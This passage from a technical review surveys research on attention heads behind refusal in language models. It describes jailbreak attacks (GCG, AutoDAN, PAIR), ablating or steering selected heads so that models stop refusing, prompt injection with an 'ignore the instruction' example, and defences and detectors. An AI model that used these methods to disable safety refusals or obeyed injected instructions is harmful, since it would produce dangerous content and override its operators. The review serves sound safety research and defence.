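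The name "continuation head" is also a hypothesis, because the tests measured answers to harmful requests, not how well the model continues ordinary text. Kwon's work gives some support to the general idea that models tend to continue from an agreeing opening. In a Qwen model without safety training, stopping the early part of the answer from attending to the forced opening reduced harmful answers from 64% to 25%. Blocking the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt had no effect. An agreeing opening can therefore lead to harmful answers even when there is no safety mechanism to defeat, though these results don't tie the effect to particular heads.

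### Restoring refusal through a few heads

Altering heads can also defend a model. In *Jailbreak Defense in LLM via Attention Head Analysis and Selective Intervention*, Arai, Shibahara and colleagues (2025) moved the outputs of selected heads towards the values they take when the model refuses. This lowered the average success rate of several attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 39.3% to 1.1%.

The group described an earlier version of the method in a Japanese paper, *LLMのアテンションヘッドに着目したジェイルブレイク攻撃の分析と防御手法の提案* (新井, 芝原 and colleagues, 2025). They took 20 harmful requests that the model refused on their own but answered with a GCG suffix attached. For each head in turn, they replaced its output in the successful attack with its output on the request without the suffix, and measured how far the probability of the response starting with "Sure" fell. That probability averaged 0.768 before any replacement.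 Replacing the output of head (4, 1) lowered it by 0.695, but for about 93% of heads the replacement changed it by less than 0.05.

The defence applies a weighted average to the heads with the largest effects:

new output = (1 − λ) · current output + λ · average output on refused requests

Setting λ to 0.75 moves each head's output three-quarters of the way to its average on 20 refused requests. The change applies only while the model predicts the first token of its answer. The researchers tested it on 160 GCG prompts and 130 from AutoDAN, an attack that rewrites prompts in natural-sounding sentences.

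| Heads altered | λ | GCG success | AutoDAN success | Harmless prompts newly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45.0% | 30.8% | – |
| (4, 1) | 1 | 13.8% | 30.8% | 0.0% |
| (10, 10) | 1 | 15.6% | 1.5% | 11.3% |
| (4, 1), (8, 17), (10, 10) | 0.75 | 2.5% | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Those three, (14, 5) and (4, 6) | 0.75 | 0.6% | 0.7% | 8.9% |

Head (4, 1) had the largest effect on GCG in the initial analysis but none on AutoDAN's success rate. A catalogue based on GCG alone would have listed it as a leading jailbreak head without showing that its role was specific to one kind of attack.

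Head (10, 10) worked against both attacks, but also made the model refuse 11.3% of harmless prompts. Its output on refused requests can evidently carry a signal that makes the model refuse even harmless requests, but this doesn't show that the model needs the head to refuse. The grader counted an attack as successful if the answer's first 32 tokens contained no phrase from a list of refusals, so some of the remaining successes may be evasive answers.

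*ASGuard* (2025), another defence that rescales selected heads, targets an attack that changes the tense of a request. The paper reports that the attack's success rate fell from 42% to 8% in a Llama model and from 51% to 8% in a Qwen model.

### The negative result in Qwen2.5-1.5B

Several groups have found that suppressing or ablating a few heads is enough to weaken refusal. Yin and colleagues suppressed a small number of heads in early layers, and *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) ablated heads that it selected with the refusal direction. Kwon looked for such heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and found none. Ablating any one of the model's 336 heads (28 layers of 12) left its refusal rate on harmful requests at 100%, as did ablating a whole layer of attention in the middle of the model.

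A null result like this could mean that the code never altered the model. Kwon therefore checked the logits, the raw scores from which the model computes its next-token probabilities. The vector of changes in the logits had a length of about 23 when a head was ablated and about 123 when layer 12 was ablated, so the interventions took effect even though the model still refused.

Removing the first attention layer, or every attention layer, brought the measured refusal rate to zero, but only because the model produced gibberish. Kwon counts an intervention as removing refusal only if it turns refusals into coherent harmful answers without doing comparable damage to answers on harmless prompts. In Phi-3-medium, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model with heavy safety training, no single component met this standard either.

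The choice of ablation may explain much of the conflict between Kwon's results and those of Zhou and colleagues. Kwon doesn't state in the main text what replaced the ablated heads' outputs. If they were replaced with zeros, the nearest comparison is scaling down in Llama-2-7B-Chat, which raised attack success by only 0.02 and 0.00 on the two datasets. Both results would then suggest that removing a head's output has little effect on refusal and that only flattening has a large one. However, scaling had a clear effect when Zhou and colleagues chose heads separately for each request. Flattening each of Qwen's 336 heads in turn would show whether the choice of ablation explains the rest of the conflict.

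Qwen2.5-1.5B is also much smaller than Llama-2-7B-Chat and comes from a different family, so it may spread refusal over more components. Size and family can't fully explain the differences in results, because flattening the top heads had a much smaller effect on Vicuna-7B than on Llama-2-7B-Chat, although the two share an architecture and base model. The training applied to the base model may also affect how much refusal depends on a few heads.

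Kwon's single-head results are easier to reconcile with those of Deng and colleagues. Kwon ablated heads while the model read plain harmful requests, which it refused every time. Removing a head could have weakened refusal slightly without changing that outcome. Deng and colleagues zeroed heads during a jailbreak that already succeeded on some requests, so a slight weakening could make it succeed on more. Kwon's tests also don't rule out a group of heads in different layers that compensate for one another, since ablating one head or one layer would leave the rest of the group in place. Kwon's result for single heads and Yin and colleagues' result for a small group could therefore both be correct.

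Grading probably explains less of the conflict. Both Kwon and Zhou and colleagues searched answers for refusal phrases. That method seems unlikely to hide a large effect in all 336 heads, and Kwon also checked whether the gibberish answers were coherent. Grading errors are more likely to affect Zhou and colleagues' figures, because their keyword list can count an odd but harmless answer as a success. If flattening does disturb the model, such answers should be more common after flattening than after scaling. Regrading both sets with a harmful-content classifier would show how much of the 0.68 is real compliance.

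## Heads identified by what they write

Under a second definition, a head counts if the vector it adds to the residual stream points towards refusal or away from it. Applying this definition takes less compute than ablation, because one run of the unaltered model gives a score for every head, whereas ablation requires a new run for each. Researchers can then compare the scores for a plain harmful request with those for the same request inside a jailbreak.

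The score is usually a projection, which measures how far the head's output extends along the refusal direction:

score of head h = (o_h · r) / |r|

Here o_h is the head's output, r is the refusal direction and |r| is the length of r. Suppose the vectors had two numbers and r were (3, 4), which has a length of 5. A head that writes (2, 1) scores (6 + 4) / 5 = 2, so it pushes towards refusal. A head that writes (−1, −3) scores −3, so it pushes away from refusal. A head that writes (8, −6) has the largest output of the three but scores 0.

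The residual stream is a sum, so its projection onto r equals the projection of the original token vector plus the scores of all the heads and MLPs so far. The scores show how much of the refusal signal at a given layer came directly from each head, but they miss indirect effects. A head would score zero if it wrote something unrelated to refusal, even if a later component turned that into a refusal.

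### Refusal and affirmation signals

He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakLens*, used an early version of this approach based on words. The last step of a language model multiplies the final vector by a matrix with one column for each token, which gives each token's logit. He and colleagues multiplied each head's output by the columns for two opposing words and took the difference:

refusal score = o_h · u_Sorry − o_h · u_Sure = o_h · (u_Sorry − u_Sure)

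The right-hand side is a projection onto the direction from "Sure" to "Sorry", without the division by length. The words are the tokens that best matched the directions of classifiers trained to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. In Llama-2-7B-Chat these were "Sorry" and "Sure". In Vicuna-7B they were "Unfortunately" and "Title", though a push towards "Title" less obviously signals compliance.

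Only a few heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat had large scores. L21H14 pushed the model most strongly towards "Sorry" on harmful prompts, and L26H04 pushed it most strongly towards "Sure" on harmless ones. He et al. call these the refusal signal head and the affirmation signal head. When they converted the heads' outputs into words, L21H14 produced fragments of apologies on harmful prompts but "Hi", "Hello" and "welcome" on harmless ones, so it may write polite openings in general. The highest-scoring heads were in the same positions in Vicuna, which has the same base model.

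The next table shows both heads' scores in Llama-2-7B-Chat under five of the seven jailbreak methods in the study. A score of 1 equals each head's baseline average, measured on plain harmful prompts for the refusal head and on harmless prompts for the affirmation head. PAIR uses one language model to rewrite prompts for another, DeepInception wraps the request in layers of fiction, and GPTFuzz varies handwritten templates.

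| Prompts | Refusal head (L21H14) | Affirmation head (L26H04) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| Plain harmful | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| GCG | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| PAIR | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| DeepInception | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| GPTFuzz | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| AutoDAN | 0.76 | 0.02 |

In experiments by He et al., GCG and PAIR left the refusal head as active as it was on plain harmful prompts, and GPTFuzz and AutoDAN barely changed the affirmation head's activity. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that every jailbreak suppresses the refusal signal and strengthens the affirmation signal.

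Across five models, prompts that shifted the two heads more also tended to score as safer on the classifiers, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. Some correlation is expected, because He and colleagues used the classifiers' directions to choose the words that define the head scores.

The scores also depend on where in the response they are measured. In some successful attacks, the model began with a refusal and then answered anyway. In one AutoDAN example, the refusal signal was strong for the first few words and then faded. A score taken only at the first word would have made the refusal head look unaffected, even though the jailbreak worked.

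The important heads were all in roughly the last third of the model. The method tends to pick out heads in this region because earlier heads influence word choice mostly through later components.

### Tracing refusal back to early heads

Yin and colleagues developed a way to score early heads as well. They started from a refusal direction in a middle layer and worked backwards through the OV circuits, using this identity:

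(W_OV x) · r = x · (W_OVᵀ r)

The superscript T means the matrix's rows and columns are swapped. The left-hand side measures how far the head's output pushes along r when its input is x. The right-hand side expresses the same number as the dot product of x and a new direction, W_OVᵀ r. If an earlier component writes along this new direction, the head turns that component's output into refusal.

Yin and colleagues added up the new directions for all the heads in a layer to get a target direction for the layer below. They repeated this down to the first layer, then scored each head by how far its output at the end of the instruction pointed along its layer's target.

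The published algorithm is only a rough guide to an early head's contribution. It keeps only routes that pass through a head in every layer, so it omits the direct route, in which the head's output travels up the residual stream unchanged. It also ignores the MLPs and the attention weights.

Yin and colleagues collected scores on harmless prompts, on harmful requests that the model refused, and on successful jailbreaks of those same requests. They started with about 10,000 attack prompts, including GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and many-shot attacks. They kept only pairs where the model refused the plain request but answered the attack, which left 176 for Llama-3-8B and 378 for Llama-2-7B. Pooling the attacks was probably unavoidable with so few pairs, but it could hide heads that matter for only one kind of attack.

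To compare two sets of scores, they used the overlap coefficient, the area that two distributions share:

overlap = ∫ min(p_1(s), p_2(s)) ds

Here p_1 and p_2 are the distributions of a head's score s on two kinds of prompt. An overlap of 1 means the distributions are identical, and 0 means they have no scores in common. Suppose a head scores low on 10% of harmful requests, medium on 20% and high on 70%, while for successful attacks the figures are 60%, 30% and 10%. Adding the smaller percentage at each level gives an overlap of 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4.

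They first kept the heads whose scores on harmful and harmless prompts had an overlap below 0.5. They then compared each of these heads' scores on plain harmful requests and on attacks. If this overlap was also below 0.5, they called the head adversarially compromised when the attack lowered its average score and safety-aligned when the attack raised it. They called the remaining heads harmful-salient. "Safety-aligned" therefore covers only heads that become more active under attack, and not the larger group that holds steady.

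| Model | Overlap threshold | Compromised | Safety-aligned | Harmful-salient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.4 | 7 | 8 | 57 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5 | 21 | 17 | 80 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.6 | 45 | 51 | 92 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.4 | 8 | 9 | 25 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.5 | 20 | 19 | 43 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.6 | 40 | 44 | 53 |

These counts cover the 416 heads in the first 13 layers of Llama-3-8B and the 480 heads in the first 15 layers of Llama-2-7B. Moving the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 multiplies the number of compromised heads by five or six, so the figure of 21 compromised heads depends mostly on the choice of threshold. The ranking of heads by overlap is more dependable, since it changed little when Yin and colleagues varied how much they smoothed the distributions (rank correlations were at least 0.92). At the 0.5 threshold, more than 60% of the compromised heads were in layers 0 to 3, and the safety-aligned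 heads were mainly in layers 5 to 12.

The comparison is between plain requests and successful attacks, so it can't separate the effect of adding an attack from the effect of the attack succeeding. Two heads that Yin and colleagues use to illustrate the compromised group, L0H11 in Llama-2-7B and L0H22 in Llama-3-8B, are in the first layer, where each token's vector still depends on that token alone. Their scores can reflect which tokens a prompt contains and their positions, but not what the prompt means in context. Attack tokens could therefore change those scores whether or not the jailbreak worked. Comparing successful attacks with failed ones on the same requests would separate the two effects, and most of the discarded attack prompts were probably failures.

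### Pushing heads against refusal

Yin and colleagues then tested whether the compromised heads can affect refusal. They gave the models plain harmful requests, which the models normally refused almost every time, and shifted the compromised heads' outputs away from refusal. The attack success rate rose to 99.5% in Llama-3-8B and 83.7% in Llama-2-7B. Shifting the same number of randomly chosen heads gave rates of 4.0% and 10.2%. Eight compromised heads were enough to produce most of the effect in both models.

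The comparison with random heads makes this stronger evidence than the scores alone, but the control isn't ideal. The compromised heads are mostly in the first four layers, where any disturbance passes through more of the model, and Yin and colleagues don't say whether they drew the random heads from the same layers.

Yin and colleagues report that the altered models' answers stayed coherent and on topic, but they did not run standard tests of ability. In one example, the request was for a way around a screening tool, and the altered model began to explain how to use the tool instead. That is neither a refusal nor the harmful answer, so whether it counts as a success depends on the grader.

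The experiment shows that pushing these heads against refusal is enough to stop the model refusing. It doesn't show that real attacks work this way, and Yin and colleagues don't claim that they do. A more direct test would restore the compromised heads' outputs during successful attacks to their values on the plain requests, then check whether the model refuses again. It would also help to know whether the artificial push was larger than the change a real attack causes.

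The number of heads involved seems to grow with model size. In Llama-3-70B, altering eight compromised heads had almost no effect, and the success rate reached 97% only when about 40 were altered. This result is preliminary, since Yin and colleagues used just 40 pairs to identify the heads and 50 requests to test them.

They also measured the refusal signal in later layers by its average absolute size. Successful attacks lowered it by about 44% in Llama-2-7B and 28% in Llama-3-8B from its level on plain harmful requests. Suppressing the safety-aligned heads during these attacks lowered the remaining signal by 18% and 14%, respectively. Some of the signal therefore survives an attack, but the safety-aligned heads account for only a modest part of what remains. The average absolute size also doesn't show whether the signal favours refusal or opposes it.

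### Which tokens change the scores

To find out why an attack lowers some heads' scores and raises others, Yin and colleagues divided each score among the tokens of the prompt. The contribution of token k to one head is

z_k = A_k · (v_k · r_h − μ) / σ

Here A_k is the attention weight from the end of the instruction to token k, v_k is the token's value vector, and r_h is the head's version of the traced direction. μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the head's projections on harmless prompts. Because the weights sum to 1, the contributions add up to the head's overall score, measured in standard deviations from μ.

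Suppose μ is 1 and σ is 2. If the request tokens receive a total weight of 0.2 and each has a projection of 2, they contribute 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If the attack tokens receive a total weight of 0.6 and each has a projection of −4, they contribute 0.6 × (−2.5) = −1.5.

In both models, the median contribution of the request tokens was within 0.15 of zero for both compromised and safety-aligned heads. But the median contribution of the attack tokens was near −1.5 for compromised heads and +1.5 for safety-aligned ones. Yin and colleagues infer that attack tokens suppress the compromised heads without erasing the model's representation of harm.

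Part of this division follows from how the heads were sorted. Heads were classed as compromised because their scores fell under attack, and the attack works by adding the attack tokens. The useful finding is that the request tokens contribute about the same to both groups.

A negative contribution also needn't mean that a token opposes refusal. If the attack tokens in the example had written nothing, they would still have contributed 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.3, because the formula subtracts the harmless average from every token. An attack can therefore lower a score just by drawing attention away from other tokens. The positive contributions to safety-aligned heads may be a response to the request rather than to the attack, because these heads lie in middle layers, where the vector at an attack token may already contain information that earlier heads copied from the request.

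### Reading the surviving signal

If a signal of harm survives a successful jailbreak, a detector should be able to use it to identify the attack. Yin and colleagues built a detector that projects components' outputs onto the refusal direction, compares the results with those from harmless prompts, and averages the highest scores. It needs one run of the model and no new training, although they chose its decision threshold using labelled examples.

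They tested it on ten datasets using macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that weights harmful and harmless prompts equally and has a maximum of 1. With Llama-3-8B the detector averaged 0.888, slightly above the 0.880 of WildGuard, a model trained for the task. With Llama-2-7B it averaged only 0.752. The detector sometimes scored much higher than the model's own refusals. On one collection of attacks, it scored 0.976, while Gemma-2B's refusals scored 0.270.

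These results support the claim that information about harm survives many jailbreaks. They don't test the division into compromised and safety-aligned heads, because the detector for Llama-3-8B averages 875 components. The detector also wrongly flagged about 58% of harmless prompts written to sound dangerous, while the model itself refused 67% of them.

### Spreading refusal over more heads

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) uses a simpler score, called RDSHA (Refusal Direction-Guided Safety Head Ablation). For each harmful prompt, it projects every head's output at the last token onto the refusal direction and ranks the heads by the absolute value of the projection. It then masks the top heads and grades the model's answers with a harmful-content classifier.

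The weakness of ignoring the sign is that a high rank shows how strongly a head writes along the direction, but not which way. In the earlier example with r = (3, 4), the head that scored −3 would rank above the head that scored 2, even though the first head pushes against refusal and removing it should make the model refuse more.

Masking a moderate number of top heads made all four models tested much more likely to give harmful answers. With 50 of its 1,024 heads masked (about 5%), Llama-3-8B gave detailed harmful answers to requests it had previously refused. Masking around 200 heads made the models incoherent, and an older Qwen model became evasive well before that. The main results include no comparison with masking random heads, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect is specific to the heads that RDSHA selects.

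In Llama-2-7B-Chat, heads 12.0, 12.1, 16.0 and 16.30 ranked among the top 50 for every prompt. Zhou and colleagues' leading head in the same model was 2-26, and most of the compromised heads are also in early layers. These findings needn't conflict. An early head is unlikely to write along a direction that forms only in the middle layers, so RDSHA will tend to miss it. Zhou and colleagues disabled heads and measured the effect, which includes any changes in later layers.

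Three kinds of automated attack lowered the combined scores of the top eight heads, though the attacks affected different heads. One reduced head 12.1's score almost to zero but raised head 16.15's.

The proposed remedy, attention head-level dropout (AHD), fine-tunes the model while randomly switching off half its heads, so that it has to learn to refuse without relying on any particular head. The model trains on its own responses to 256 harmful instructions. It also trains on harmless examples, with all the heads left on.

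After AHD, masking the top heads raised the rate of harmful answers much more slowly, which is fairly direct evidence that refusal depended on more heads than before. Jailbreaks that had succeeded on 38% to 100% of prompts succeeded on 2% or less in three of the four models. The fourth, Qwen2-7B, still gave harmful answers to 21% of prompts from one AutoDAN variant. Most scores on knowledge and reasoning tests changed by less than two percentage points, and refusals of harmless prompts changed by a similar amount.

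The main results lack an important comparison with the same fine-tuning done with no heads switched off. Extra training on refusals could account for some of the resistance to jailbreaks, even if it did not spread refusal over more heads.

### Heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) studied why some of these models recognise a harmful request while thinking and then answer it. (Qingyu Yin led this group, and Yanchen Yin led the study of compromised heads.) The group trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a token's vector how likely the model is to refuse. In poorly aligned models, the estimate rose during the reasoning, levelled off at a high value, and dropped sharply at the fixed template tokens that end the thinking. Better-aligned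 models showed little or no drop.

To find the heads responsible, they applied the probe to one head's output at a time:

score of head h = o_h · w + b

The weights w act as a refusal direction and b is a constant, so this is again a projection. A small set of heads, mostly in deeper layers, scored strongly negative at the point of the drop, and Yin, Leong and colleagues call these refusal suppression heads. Ablating the most negative 3% of heads reduced attack success rates to below 10%. Before any change, two of the models had answered about 32% of the plain harmful requests in JailbreakBench.

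Here, the heads weaken refusal when they work normally, and removing them makes the model safer. Many of the requests contained no jailbreak, so the heads are better described as linked to failures of refusal than to jailbreaks. Yin, Leong and colleagues warn that ablation could harm other abilities and that other components may compensate for the missing heads. As a more practical remedy, they fine-tuned the models on the examples with the largest drops. Training on 700 examples gave attack success rates of 3% to 5% on JailbreakBench, compared with 1% to 2.5% for the full set of about 40,000.

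Like the refusal direction, the probe may mix refusal with dangerous subject matter, because its training examples were harmful prompts the model refused and harmless prompts it answered. The high values during the reasoning may partly reflect harmful subject matter rather than refusal. Training a probe on harmful prompts alone, some refused and some answered, would remove this ambiguity.

### Attention layers and MLPs

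None of these head scores measures how much of the refusal signal comes from MLPs. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, compared attention layers with MLPs in four models, but didn't separate the heads within each layer. They looked for a small set of attention layers and MLPs where removing the refusal direction from their outputs had the same effect on refusal as removing it from the residual stream.

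Between 28% and 48% of the components before the chosen layer were enough to reproduce 88% to 101% of the effect. Each set contained two to five attention layers and seven to nine MLPs, but Siu and colleagues found that attention layers supplied most of the signal that distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts. The MLPs' contributions were more spread out, and some of them opposed refusal. Attention heads are therefore a sensible place to look first, but a list of heads alone leaves out components that help build the refusal signal or work against it. He and colleagues had already found an opposing component in Llama-2-7B-Chat, an MLP in layer 22 that pushed strongly towards "Sure".

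The models' refusals also differed in how much they depended on the selected components. When Siu and colleagues altered only the other components, the attack success rate was 1.6% in Gemma2-2B and 3.3% in Phi4-Mini, but 17.8% in Mistral-Small-3.2 and 34.6% in Qwen3-4B. The last two models seem to have more redundant routes to refusal. Similar redundancy might explain why Kwon found no single essential head in a smaller Qwen model.

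### The assumption of a single direction

All five studies score components against one direction at a time, but not all use the same one. He and colleagues use the difference between two words. Yin, Leong and colleagues use the weights of a probe, and the others start from Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction. A head may score highly on one of these and not on another. If refusal also depends on other directions, heads that write along those will score close to zero and be missing from the catalogue.

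Yin and colleagues acknowledge this and cite work that describes refusal as a cone containing many directions. Their tracing method could process several directions one after another, but they tried only one. Siu and colleagues likewise limit their claim to how one direction forms.

A single direction can also combine distinct concepts, which matters most for the safety-aligned heads. If these heads push towards refusal during a successful jailbreak, why the model still complies needs explaining. Other components may outweigh them, or the heads may mainly signal dangerous subject matter, which the refusal direction may partly reflect. The second explanation fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models usually still represent a request as harmful when a GCG suffix makes them answer it. It also fits the detector's false alarms on harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

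Zhao and colleagues' work suggests a way to test whether the safety-aligned heads write information about harm, refusal or both. The test would score the heads separately against a harmfulness direction, taken at the end of the user's message, and a refusal direction, taken at the last template token.

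## Heads identified by where they attend

A third definition uses only attention patterns. A head counts if its attention moves from the request tokens to the attack tokens when an attack works. Measuring this requires one run per prompt and software that exposes the attention weights, but no refusal direction. Unlike the dominance score, the measure leaves out the OV circuit, so it doesn't show what the head copies.

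The basic quantity is the sum of a head's weights on a group of tokens G, from the last position in the prompt, n:

attention on G = Σ_{j in G} A_nj

A head that gives three request tokens weights of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.15 has a total attention of 0.30 on the request. If an attack lowers this total to 0.10, the other 0.20 moves to tokens outside the request, but not necessarily to the attack tokens. Some of it may go to the chat template or to an attention sink.

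### The effect of prompt length

A longer prompt can lower this sum even if the head works as before. Suppose a head attends equally to every token. In a 20-token prompt, five request tokens get 5/20 = 0.25 of its attention. If an attack extends the prompt to 200 tokens, they get 5/200 = 0.025. Adding 180 tokens of harmless text would cause the same tenfold drop.

Heads that attend unequally have the same problem, because softmax divides each token's exponentiated score by the total. If R is the total for the request tokens, O the total for the rest of the original prompt and E the total for the added tokens, then the request's share is

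before: R / (R + O)
after: R / (R + O + E)

E is always positive, so the share falls unless the scores of the original tokens change. How far it falls depends on the head. With R = 1, O = 3 and E = 10, the share drops from 0.25 to 0.07, a loss of 71%. If the head has a strong attention sink, so that O is 99, the same added tokens reduce the share by only 9%. Ranking heads by how much attention the request loses could therefore partly rank them by how little they attend to sinks.

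The simplest way to avoid this confound is to compare successful and failed attacks of the same length. Another is to pad the plain request with harmless text that matches the attack text in position and number of tokens. Averaging the weights per token is only a partial remedy, because it works for a head that attends equally to everything but not for one that favours recent tokens. Such a head will attend less to a request if a suffix separates it from the end of the prompt.

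### Attention slipping

*Attention Slipping* measures how much of a head's attention to the request survives an attack:

attention rate = attention on the request during the attack / attention on the request alone

The main experiment followed GCG as it searched for suffixes for 100 harmful requests on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma2, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. In Gemma2-9B, the median rate across all heads fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3 over 2,000 steps. It also fell clearly in the other three models.

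The suffix had 60 tokens throughout the search, so its length can't explain why the rate fell from 0.8 to 0.3. The length may explain why the rate was already below 1 before the search had improved the suffix.

AutoDAN and many-shot jailbreaks don't offer such a clear progression from failure to success, so the researchers started with finished attacks and replaced between 12.5% and 100% of the attack tokens with the placeholder "x". The more of the attack they left intact, the more often it succeeded and the less attention the request received. This also controls for length, but ordinary prose may attract more attention than a row of x's, whether or not it is an attack. Replacing the attack with harmless prose of the same length would be a better control.

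In these experiments, attention to the request falls as attacks become more effective, but this doesn't establish that the fall causes the jailbreak, because the search changes everything else about the suffix at the same time. The paper maps the attention rate of every head in Gemma2-9B but doesn't select particular heads for a catalogue.

The paper's proposed defence, attention sharpening, also acts on every head. It divides the attention scores by a temperature T below 1 before applying softmax, while keeping the total attention on the prompt the same. In the "Rain fell all night" example, setting T to 0.5 doubles the scores from 2, 1, 0 and 0 to 4, 2, 0 and 0. The weights change from 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08 to 0.85, 0.12, 0.02 and 0.02, so the largest weight grows and the others shrink.

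This calculation doesn't single out the request. If a head already attends mostly to the attack tokens, sharpening makes it attend to them even more. The paper suggests that this could also stop an attack, because the model may lose track of the request and fail to give a relevant harmful answer. A lower attack success rate therefore doesn't show that attention has returned to the request.

The researchers tested the defence on GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and many-shot prompts that had succeeded against the undefended models. They compared it with Token Highlighter, which weakens the tokens that contribute most to a jailbreak, and SmoothLLM, which randomly alters copies of a prompt and combines the answers. The table gives averages over the four models.

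| Defence | Attack success rate | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 83.2% |
| Attention sharpening | 0.51 | 80.7% |
| Token Highlighter | 0.48 | 82.9% |
| SmoothLLM | 0.29 | 66.1% |

Sharpening needs no extra computation, but about half the attacks still worked, with success rates from 28% on Gemma2 to 75% on Mistral. Token Highlighter did slightly better on both measures, though it needs extra memory and computation. When the researchers ran the GCG search against models with sharpening, the strongest setting reduced the average success rate from 42% to 23%. Most of that reduction came from Qwen2.5, where the rate fell from 63% to 11%. The strongest setting also lowered the quality of ordinary answers.

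### Selecting heads by whether the attack worked

To find individual heads, Li, Jiang and Wei (2025), in *DETAM*, compared jailbreak prompts that a model refused with jailbreak prompts that worked. For each head, they calculated the average weight per request token, a_R, and per attack token, a_A, and then the relative difference:

S = (a_R − a_A) / a_R

They averaged S over each group of prompts and subtracted:

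ΔS = average S when the model refuses − average S when the attack works

Suppose a head gives each request token 0.02 of its attention and each attack token 0.01 when the model refuses, and the reverse when the attack works. S is 0.5 in the first case and −1 in the second, so ΔS is 1.5.

A head that attends equally to all tokens has an S of 0 at any prompt length, so the method avoids the simplest form of the length confound. But it doesn't require the two groups to contain the same kinds of attack, so if long role-play templates succeed more often than short suffixes, ΔS may partly reflect where the request sits in the prompt. S also can't exceed 1 but has no lower limit, so a single prompt could dominate the average for its group. For example, a prompt where a_R is 0.001 and a_A is 0.02 has an S of −19.

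The paper describes the selected heads inconsistently, as those with strongly negative ΔS in its method section and strongly positive ΔS in its later analysis. The second version fits the paper's explanation that the model attends more to the request when it refuses.

The defence asks a language model to identify the user's core intention, then increases the selected heads' attention to the corresponding tokens while the model generates the first few tokens of its answer. Taken literally, the published formula would change nothing, because it multiplies entries of the causal mask that are normally zero for visible tokens. The surrounding text describes amplifying the attention weights on the request tokens and normalising again. If the request had 0.10 of a head's attention, multiplying its weights by 5 would raise its share to 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.90), or about 0.36.

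Li and colleagues tested the defence on attacks that included GCG, DeepInception and RS, which finds suffixes by random search. They also used 200 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection based on tactics from real conversations with chatbots. The success rates come from a keyword grader.

| Model | Prompts | No defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Five attacks | 46.0% | 1.2% |
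| Vicuna-13B | Five attacks | 81.8% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Three attacks | 63.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Three attacks | 25.0% | 1.7% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | WildJailbreak | 18.5% | 10.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | WildJailbreak | 76.5% | 26.5% |

The defence was less effective on WildJailbreak, which is probably closer to what users write. It also made Llama-2-7B-Chat refuse more of the harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts in XSTest. Refusals rose from 32.0% to 66.4%, although two competing defences raised them to about 78%. Some of the protection may therefore come from greater caution in general, but refusals on a harder set of such prompts fell from 92.3% to 85.7%, which doesn't fit that explanation.

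Li and colleagues also claim that the selected heads transfer to other models of the same family and architecture. They altered the heads in Llama-3-8B that had the same labels as those selected in Llama-2. The success rate of RS attacks fell from 96% to 4%, whereas altering randomly chosen heads reduced it to 22%.

This is weak evidence for transfer, because it comes from one pair of models and one attack. Most of the drop also occurred with random heads, so increasing attention to the request matters more here than the choice of heads. The gap between 22% and 4% still needs explaining, since head labels don't normally carry over between separately trained models. The selected heads may lie in layers where the intervention works well in both models. Drawing the random heads from the same layers would test this.

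### Prompt injection

The clearest method for selecting heads by an attention shift comes from work on prompt injection. In this attack, an application gives the model an instruction and some data, and the attacker hides another instruction in the data. For example, an application may ask a model to judge the tone of a review that contains an instruction to print a particular word. Unlike a jailbreak, prompt injection needn't overcome a refusal. Printing the word is harmless in itself, so safety training wouldn't lead the model to refuse.

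A shift in attention can mean different things in prompt injections and jailbreaks. After a successful injection, the model can ignore the original instruction completely, but a jailbroken model still has to answer the harmful request. A head that stops attending to the request during a jailbreak may have lost information needed for refusal, but other heads must still carry enough information about the request to produce the answer.

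Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, selected heads with 30 random sentences and a simple instruction to say a given word. They ran each sentence as it was, then again with an added command to ignore the instruction and say something else. For each head, they summed the attention from the last token to the original instruction and calculated

selection score = (μ_normal − k · σ_normal) − (μ_attack + k · σ_attack)

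Here μ is the mean of the head's attention on the instruction and σ is its standard deviation. They kept heads with a score above zero and set k to 4, which requires a wide gap in attention between normal and attacked prompts. Suppose a head's mean is 0.60 on normal prompts and 0.20 on attacked ones, with standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.05. Its score is (0.60 − 0.16) − (0.20 + 0.20) = 0.04, so it is narrowly kept. If the second standard deviation were 0.07, the score would be −0.04 and the head would be excluded.

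The test selects only about 0.3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B, or roughly three out of 1,024. In the five models studied, most of the selected heads were in the first few layers or the middle ones. Hung and colleagues call the selected heads' average attention on the instruction the focus score, and they detected injections by flagging prompts with a low score.

They measured accuracy with AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal prompt. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Across the five models, the detector scored 0.99 to 1.00 on one benchmark and 0.97 to 0.99 on another, called deepset. Selecting the right heads helped. With Llama-3-8B on deepset, the detector scored 0.82 using every head and 0.99 using only the selected 0.3%.

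The attacked sentences were longer than the normal ones, so length could have confounded the selection of heads. Hung and colleagues checked for this in Llama-3-8B by varying the length of the data, with and without an added attack. The focus score fell only slightly as the data got longer. This suggests that length had little effect on the selected heads within the range tested, but padding the normal sentences to match the attacked ones would have been a more direct control.

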